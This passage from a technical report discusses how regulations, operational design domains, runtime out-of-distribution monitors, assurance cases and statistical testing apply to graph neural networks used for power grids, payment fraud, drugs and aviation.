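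ICH M7, an international guideline on drug impurities that could damage DNA, lets companies assess some impurities with two models, one based on expert rules and one on statistics. Both models should follow the OECD principles. If neither flags an impurity, the company may not need to test it for DNA damage in the laboratory. A GNN could in principle serve as the statistical model. If it confidently missed a harmful impurity, the error would be more dangerous than a similar one in early drug discovery, where later experiments would probably catch it.

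The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance in January 2025 on AI that supports decisions about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. Companies should first define the question the model helps answer and its context of use, which is the model's exact role and scope. They should then assess the risk based on how much the decision depends on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be. A prediction needs stronger evidence if it replaces an experiment than if it supports one. The draft excludes drug discovery, so it wouldn't cover a search like the one that found halicin.

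A second FDA draft from the same month covers medical devices. It recommends that manufacturers describe the patients and conditions a device is meant for and plan how to monitor its performance after release. Under the agency's December 2024 guidance on planned changes, a manufacturer that foresees a shift can ask for approval in advance to update a model in a specified way, for example to adapt it to a new scanner, and say how it will test the result.

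Under US law, some software that advises doctors doesn't count as a medical device, if the doctor can independently review the reasons for its advice. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify for this exemption, so a GNN that works from brain scans, like the autism model of Parisot, Ktena and colleagues, would probably count as a medical device.

### Bank models and a legal limit on fraud

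In 2011, the Federal Reserve and another US bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued influential guidance on model risk. They asked banks to document a model's limits and have people independent of its developers challenge it. They also asked banks to check that any use beyond the model's original scope was valid, and to keep checking whether changes in their products, customers or markets had made the model unsuitable. Such changes fit the description of distribution shift fairly well, but the guidance sets no limit on errors and does not include a check on each input.

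The European Central Bank's 2025 guide to internal models includes a section on machine learning. The guide covers models that banks use to calculate how much capital they need, so it would not normally apply to a fraud detector.

EU payment law does set numerical limits. Customers usually have to confirm an online payment in two ways, for example with a password and a code sent to their phone. Under a 2018 regulation, a payment provider may skip this step for payments it judges low-risk if its overall fraud rate is low enough. For cards, fraud can be at most 0.13% of the value of payments to skip the step for payments of up to €100, 0.06% for those of up to €250, and 0.01% for those of up to €500.

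A provider that handles €1 billion in online card payments per quarter could therefore have up to €1.3 million in fraud and keep the exemption for payments of up to €100. To keep the exemption for payments of up to €500, it could have only €100,000 in fraud. If its fraud rate stays above the relevant limit for two quarters in a row, it loses that exemption.

The regulation also requires providers to look in real time for abnormal spending, signs of malicious software and known types of fraud, whether they use a GNN, a decision tree or fixed rules. However, the fraud rate counts only fraud that gets through, so a provider could stay within the limit by refusing many honest customers.

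### The requirements compared

| Rule | Must somebody define a domain of use? | Is monitoring required in operation? | Does it set a number? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act, high-risk systems** | Yes, through the intended purpose and conditions of use | Yes, through logs and human oversight; no OOD detector specified | No; the provider sets thresholds and declares accuracy |
| **EASA concept paper (2024)** | Yes, for the system and for the model's inputs | Yes, of the inputs' range and distribution | None for the model alone |
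| **IEC 61508 (2010)** | Yes, in the specification of each safety function | Yes, mainly to find faults | Yes, mostly for hardware failures |
| **ISO 21448 (2022)** | Yes | Yes, through data from vehicles in use | No; the manufacturer justifies its own |
| **OECD principles and REACH** | Yes, and REACH requires each substance to be inside it | Checked for each prediction that replaces a test | No |
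| **FDA drafts (2025)** | Yes, as a context of use or intended use | Recommended | No |
| **US bank guidance (2011)** | Yes, through documented limits | Yes, of the model's continuing suitability | No |
| **EU payment rules (2018)** | No | Yes, of each payment | Yes, a maximum fraud rate |

The rows differ in legal force. The AI Act, REACH and the payment rules are binding law. Standards become binding mainly when a law or contract refers to them. Guidance describes what a regulator expects of companies but doesn't create the same duty.

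### Should the law set a number?

Regulators have good reason not to write an error rate into a general AI law, because the right rate depends on the use. A laboratory can retest 5% of familiar molecules, but a bank that stopped 5% of ordinary payments would soon lose customers. Article 15 therefore requires a level of accuracy appropriate to the system and calls on the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. The draft on risk management likewise ties acceptable risk to the intended purpose and the current state of the art.

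A numerical threshold would also mean little without a fixed test. If the law required detectors to catch 70% of OOD inputs, NODESAFE would pass on the French Twitch users and fail badly on the Russian ones, so a provider could choose a test that its detector would pass. Graph detection has no test that everyone accepts as a stand-in for real use, and if the law relied on a poor test, providers could comply with detectors that work only on that test.

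Critics argue that the wording of Article 15 leaves too much open. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the article. Words such as "appropriate" and "consistently" are hard to apply to a model whose accuracy depends on the grid or country where it is used. A provider can't be sure in advance that it complies, and an injured person would struggle to prove a violation.

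Standards have so far not supplied the detail usually expected of them. Work on robustness has barely started as a separate project, and the draft on risk management leaves the decision to the provider. For now, a company that sells a grid model can decide how many failures are acceptable, choose the test and declare the result. An outside assessor may check the work, but has no common limit on failures to compare it with.

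The payment rules offer one solution, which is to limit the harm and let the provider choose the method. They work because fraud is common enough to count every quarter and the losses are only financial. A regulator can't wait two quarters to see how many people a grid model or a car injures. It could instead name the shifts a provider must test, such as an unseen grid or a new road layout, and require the provider to publish the miss rate for each. The provider would still set the limit, but would have to do so before the test, as Article 9 already requires. Customers could then compare its results with those of its competitors.

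## What would a graph system have to demonstrate before anyone relies on it?

Most rules let providers choose their own limits and tests, so a provider first has to write down which graphs its system should handle. Until then, a miss rate means little, because studies can classify the same graph differently. The French Twitch network, for example, was in distribution in one study and out of distribution in another. The provider then needs evidence of how often the system gives harmful answers for the graphs it accepts, and of what happens to the graphs it rejects.

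### Writing down the domain

*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) describes the conditions a model is intended for, called its operational design domain (ODD), with a hierarchical list of attributes and a set of statements. Each statement includes or excludes a range of values. The top-level attributes are scenery, environment and dynamic elements. None of these covers how things are linked, so a graph needs its own list of attributes.

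The table gives invented limits for two models. One checks whether a regional power grid could survive line failures, and the other scores payments at a bank.

| Attribute | Grid model | Payment model |
|---|---|---|
| Node and edge types | Buses; lines and transformers | Personal accounts, cards and devices; payments and shared use |
| Size | 1,100 to 1,300 buses | Up to 5,000 nodes within two links |
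| Degree | 1 to 12 connections per bus | 1 to 200 links per account |
| Permitted topology changes | Any one or two connections out of service, if the grid stays in one piece | New accounts and payments, but no merger with another bank's network |
| Feature ranges | Demand between 40% and 110% of last year's peak | Payments of €1 to €10,000 |
| Dependencies between features | No solar output at night | More than 20 payments an hour only from accounts over 90 days old |
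| Known classes | Within limits, overloaded | Ordinary, stolen card, account takeover |
| Age of the data | Grid map under five minutes old; training data under two years old | Links from the past six months; training data under 90 days old |

A program must be able to check every input against every entry. The limits on size and degree can't replace the limit on topology. A grid with three failed lines may have a normal number of buses and normal degrees, but it is outside this domain because the developers tested the model with only two.

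Chemists already use an applicability domain to define the molecules for which a model's predictions are considered reliable. The OECD (2023) provides separate checklists for a model and for its individual predictions. Developers of graph systems in other fields could also assess the two separately, since a good model can still receive an input for which it shouldn't make a prediction.

### Where the aviation methods stop

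Experts often can't list every relevant condition in advance. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, therefore derive the domain from recorded conditions. Around each one they place a bell-shaped function that equals 1 at that point and falls towards 0 with distance. If $\alpha_i(x)$ is the value of the $i$-th function at a new condition $x$, the overall affinity is

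$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_i \big(1 - \alpha_i(x)\big)$$

A condition with values of 0.6 and 0.5 from two recorded points, and almost nothing from the rest, has an affinity of 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The condition belongs to the domain if its affinity exceeds a threshold. If a condition known to be outside the domain scores too high, the method narrows the nearby functions until the score is low enough to exclude it. Unlike a single boundary around all the data, the resulting domain can leave out gaps between groups of recorded conditions.

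The method requires a fixed list of continuous parameters, such as altitude and speed, and a changing graph doesn't provide one because adding a node lengthens the list. Renumbering the nodes also rearranges the adjacency matrix without changing the network, so two copies of the same network could appear far apart.

Developers could instead apply the method to summaries, such as the number of nodes and the average degree. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a report by EASA and the flight-software company Daedalean, explains that if the summaries of new data don't follow the expected distribution, the data don't either, but that normal summaries don't prove the data are normal. For example, the networks that Cai and colleagues rewired would pass this check.

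### From input to review

A monitored graph system could work as follows:

1. A program checks that the input is complete and recent, and compares it with an independent source. For a grid, it compares the map of connected lines with the power measured on each line.
2. It checks every limit in the ODD, including the permitted topology changes.
3. A detector calculates an OOD score and compares it with a threshold, which conformal calibration can set.
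4. If the input has passed so far, the GNN produces an answer.
5. A separate program checks the answer, for example against the power-balance equations and the lines' limits.
6. A switch either releases the answer or passes the case to a fallback, such as a conventional solver or a person.
7. The system logs the input (for a node, including its neighbourhood), scores, software versions and decision.
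8. Reviewers examine the flagged cases and a random sample of the accepted ones.

The first step matters because every later step uses the same graph. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) makes the general point that a monitor's validity depends on the representation through which it observes the physical system.

Rejection is also more complicated for nodes than for images. Discarding one image from a camera system leaves the others unchanged. But when a bank withholds the prediction for a suspicious account, message passing still carries that account's features to its neighbours. If every account has ten links and the GNN uses two rounds of message passing, the account can affect up to 100 others. The bank has to decide whether to remove the account and recalculate, or to treat the neighbours' predictions as suspect too. Removing the account changes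 the graph, so the bank has to repeat the checks.

Only the random sample in the last step can reveal errors that passed every check. If reviewers find no mistakes in 3,000 randomly chosen accepted cases, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 accepted cases are wrong.

### A monitor in flight

Researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) have built and flown much of this design for camera images. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes their work to stop an air taxi from landing on people. They substituted a six-rotor drone for the taxi and mannequins for the people. A neural network marked each person it found in the camera image.

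The team allowed the drone to fly up to 100 metres high and at up to 15 metres per second, but the model's operational design domain covered only heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres per second, and camera angles within 10 degrees of vertical. One monitor checked these limits and the drone's position using sensors other than the camera. A second measured each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and number of edges, and compared them with those of the training images.

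A safety switch treated the network's detections as trustworthy only if both monitors passed the image. In the team's design, a warning light and a count of recent rejections help the pilot decide whether to abort. The pilot also sees every image, so a rejection doesn't hide the landing site.

The drone made twelve flights in October 2022 and recorded 6,993 images, and the team labelled a random sample of 587. Over all flights, 74% of the network's detections were correct and it found 51% of the mannequins. On images taken within the operational design domain (ODD), which limited altitude, speed and angle, 96% of detections were correct and the network found 87% of the mannequins. Applying these simple limits therefore removed most of the errors. The improvement would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because half the flights broke at least one limit on purpose.

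The network still missed 13% of the mannequins within its ODD, and misses are the dangerous error in a landing. Torens and colleagues suggest that a hovering aircraft could examine the site several times. Three looks would reduce the miss rate to 0.2% if the misses were independent, but a person the network misses in one image will probably look much the same in the next, so the real reduction is likely to be smaller.

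On the last flight, layers of adhesive tape blurred the lens. The edge measure stayed at or below 0.01 in these images and at or above 0.1 in the other images, while the other three measures hardly changed. A monitor that checked only brightness would have missed the fault, so the choice of measures matters as much as the threshold.

The experiment did not include a complete safety system. The monitors were not connected to the autopilot, and they ran on the same computer as the network, so one hardware fault could have disabled both. Torens and colleagues also ask when a rejected model may resume work. If a grid's demand hovers around its upper limit, a simple switch would keep alternating between the GNN and the solver. An operator could avoid this by requiring demand to stay inside the domain for, say, ten minutes before the GNN takes over again.

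### The assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts with a main claim and divides it into smaller ones until evidence directly supports each one. It also states its assumptions, so that an assessor can look for facts that would defeat the argument.

For the grid model, the main claim might be that the system classifies a dangerous failure as safe in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases.

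| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The ODD includes everything that affects safety | Hazard analysis and records of past blackouts | A blackout caused by an unlisted condition |
| The system recognises grids outside the ODD | Miss rates for each kind of shift | A rewired grid with normal summaries |
| Accepted answers are accurate enough | Tests on separate data from within the ODD | Test cases that closely resemble the training data |
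| The fallback answers in time | Timed trials at peak demand | A storm that raises the number of flags and slows the solver |
| The evidence still applies | Logs and repeated tests | New lines or solar farms since the last test |

The main claim needs all five, so an excellent detector can't make up for a solver that returns its answer too late. EASA wants the assurance effort to match both the safety risk and how much people rely on the system. A GNN used only to set the order in which a solver examines cases needs a much shorter argument than one whose answers nobody checks.

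### A risk budget

A risk budget adds up the ways in which a harmful answer can get through. Suppose that 1% of inputs are OOD, the detector misses 26% of them and the model answers half of those wrongly. The 26% is roughly NODESAFE's miss rate on Cora's structure test, and the other two figures are assumptions. The result is

$$0.01 \times 0.26 \times 0.5 = 0.0013$$

or 1.3 harmful errors per 1,000 cases, if every wrong answer does harm. Errors on familiar inputs and mistakes by the fallback come on top. The table assumes that the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs, that the model gets 0.2% of those wrong, and that the fallback gets 1% of its cases wrong.

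| Source | Calculation | Errors per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar inputs that the detector misses | 1% × 26% × 50% | 1.3 |
| Familiar inputs that it accepts | 99% × 95% × 0.2% | 1.9 |
| Flagged inputs that the fallback gets wrong | 5.7% × 1% | 0.6 |
| Total | | 3.8 |

Even a perfect out-of-distribution detector would remove only about a third of this total. An output check that catches 90% of wrong answers would reduce the first two rows from 3.2 to 0.3, and the fallback would then be the largest source of error.

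At the lowest integrity level in IEC 61508, a function in continuous use may fail dangerously at most once in 100,000 hours. If the system handles one case an hour, the missed OOD inputs alone cause 130 failures in that time, and the full budget gives about 375. To meet the target, separate protection, such as relays that disconnect overloaded lines, would have to prevent more than 99.7% of the harm. The comparison is rough, but better training alone is unlikely to close a gap this large.

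The error rate can also be much higher on some days than the average suggests. If a storm raises the share of OOD inputs from 1% to 20%, errors on the OOD inputs that the detector misses rise from 1.3 to 26 per 1,000 inputs, just when the grid can least tolerate them. Multiplying the three percentages also assumes that the model is equally accurate on the OOD inputs that the detector catches and the ones that it misses. A provider can avoid that assumption by directly counting the inputs that the system accepts and gets wrong.

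### Thirty thousand cases without a failure

A system that fails in 1 of every 10,000 cases may easily pass a test of 10,000 cases. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 independent cases without a failure, or about 47,000 if there is one failure. If the developers change the model to correct a fault, they have to start again with new cases. For a limit of one failure in 100,000 hours, the test would have to run for 300,000 hours, or about 34 years, without a failure.

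The calculation requires independent test cases drawn from the conditions the system will face in use, but linked nodes are not independent. Suppose 30,000 test accounts belong to 300 groups of 100, and the model gets each group either entirely right or entirely wrong. The test then has only 300 independent cases, and passing all of them shows a failure rate below 1%, rather than the 0.01% that 30,000 independent cases would support.

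The GENCO team published four million cases, but they come from eight simulated grids. When testing whether a model works on new grids, each grid counts as one case. Passing on all eight would show only that the model fails on fewer than 31% of new grids, and only if the eight are a random sample.

A system can also have a low failure rate in tests that miss parts of its domain. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) measures coverage for a system that tells pilots how to avoid another aircraft. It divides each of the system's five variables into small ranges, which gives 55,296,000 combinations. Fixing two of the variables, including the other aircraft's vertical speed, reduces the number to 192,000.

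They then used physics to exclude encounters that could not lead to a collision. An aircraft can climb or descend at no more than 3,200 feet per minute, and the danger zone extends 100 feet above and below the other aircraft. Ten seconds before the two are closest, a vertical gap of more than

$$100 + \frac{3{,}200}{60} \times 10 \approx 633 \text{ feet}$$

is therefore safe. Removing these cases and those in which the aircraft were moving apart left 76,416 combinations. The team's existing data contained 1.97 million records but covered only 2,001 of the combinations, or 2.6%. Stefani and colleagues had not collected the data with coverage in mind, but the result shows that a huge dataset can leave most of a domain untested. Most of the reduction came from fixing the two variables, so the result applies only when the other aircraft flies level.

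A grid would be much harder to cover with tests. With 20 levels of demand, ten levels of solar output and 4.5 million possible pairs of failed lines, there are 900 million combinations. The method also doesn't handle purely categorical variables, such as which line has failed. A combination counts as covered once a single test falls within it, but as Stefani and colleagues point out, the model may still give the wrong answer there.

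### Choosing test data and repeating tests

The test data should differ from the training data in the same way that future inputs will. Dario and colleagues put all images of the same runway in either the training set or the validation set, because a random split would have put near-copies in both. Graph developers similarly need to keep each linked group in one set when they make claims about performance on new groups.

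- For fraud, developers can train on earlier months and test on later ones. They need a gap long enough for banks to confirm the training labels, and they have to remove links that didn't yet exist at the time of each decision.
- For a new region, hospital or power grid, they should hold out several whole networks, because a single one might happen to be easy.
- For new molecules, they should hold out groups of chemically similar molecules as well as scaffolds. Fooladi and colleagues found that holding out scaffolds was only slightly harder for models than a random split.

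A detector should be tested on shifts that do not closely resemble those used to design or tune it. The English and Spanish Twitch users, for example, were too similar to each other.

EASA lists monitoring in operation and the management of changes among the evidence that aviation authorities need. A graph system should be tested again after the introduction of a new type of node or edge, retraining, a software change or conversion to another file format. One such conversion altered KONTOGRAPH's alerts.

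The number of flags can reveal less obvious changes. If a detector flags 5% of familiar inputs and the bank checks 10,000 a day, it should get about 500 flags. If cases were independent, 600 flags in a day would be more than four standard deviations above average. But linked accounts produce flags in bursts, so the bank should compare the count with past variation instead. It should also investigate an unusually low count, which could mean that fraudsters have learned to look ordinary. Some changes don't affect the number of flags, so the system also needs a fixed date for its next test.

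### Is the monitor another unproven model?

A learned detector can fail for the same reasons as the model it monitors. Christensen and colleagues excluded neural out-of-distribution detectors from their method because such a detector would need its own training, assurance and operational design domain. A monitor for that detector would raise the same problem.

Cima and colleagues object more broadly to relying on monitors. Recognising danger can be as hard as the original task, and when it is, they think developers would do better to work on the model instead. There may also be no safe fallback. A car can brake to a standstill, but that is dangerous on a motorway. Even a perfect monitor only detects the model's failures and doesn't make them less frequent.

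Dario and colleagues' results support the objection. Their runway detector was wrong on 20.2% of simulated images. With three monitors, the share of images that were both wrong and accepted fell to 10.5%, but the monitors also rejected 31.1% of all images needlessly. They accepted 59.2% of the images in total, so

$$\frac{10.5}{59.2} \approx 17.7\%$$

of the accepted answers were still wrong, hardly better than without monitors. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have reduced the 20.2% to about 12%. Dario and colleagues conclude that systems monitored in this way are not yet available often enough for safety-critical use.

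On deliberately damaged images, a monitor of simple image properties let almost no errors through when the brightening or ordinary blur was strong, because it rejected every image. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) describes this extreme case, in which a monitor makes a neural network safe by never letting an input pass without a warning. With a moderate frosted-glass blur, the image-property monitor missed about 85% of the errors.

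The safety argument doesn't have to depend on a learned monitor. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes an arrangement in which a decision block detects an error and switches from a neural controller to one that performs less well but has much stronger evidence of safety. This works if the check is simpler than the task. For example, checking a proposed power-grid solution against the power-balance equations is much easier than solving them. In chemistry, the check can be an experiment. *Guidance on the use of QSAR models to predict genotoxicity*, from the UK advisory committee COM, describes how assessors combine predictions with experimental data and expert review.

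The check also has to fail for different reasons than the model. Suppose the model is wrong in 1% of cases and the check misses 1% of its errors. If the failures are independent, 1 wrong answer in 10,000 cases gets through. If a tenth of the model's errors come from a faulty grid map that also makes the check miss them, about 11 in 10,000 get through. Two neural networks trained on the same data could easily share such a weakness, whereas a meter on the line would expose the faulty map.

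A learned detector can still contribute if it can add rejections but cannot override another check's rejection. Cima and colleagues describe an automatic taxiing system in which a neural network's out-of-distribution warning could stop the aircraft. The system's developers did not count the network as a trusted component, so they did not rely on it to enforce safety.

For a power grid, simple checks and a tested solver can provide most of the safety argument. Payment fraud has no equation to check against, and both refusing and accepting a payment can harm a customer. A car often has to act before another method can check the GNN's output. In these two uses, the GNN and its detector have to meet the target together, and showing that they do again takes the 30,000 independent cases. Cima and colleagues recommend giving the learned part as little to do as possible. For example, a GNN could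 estimate where another vehicle is heading while conventional software enforces the minimum distance.
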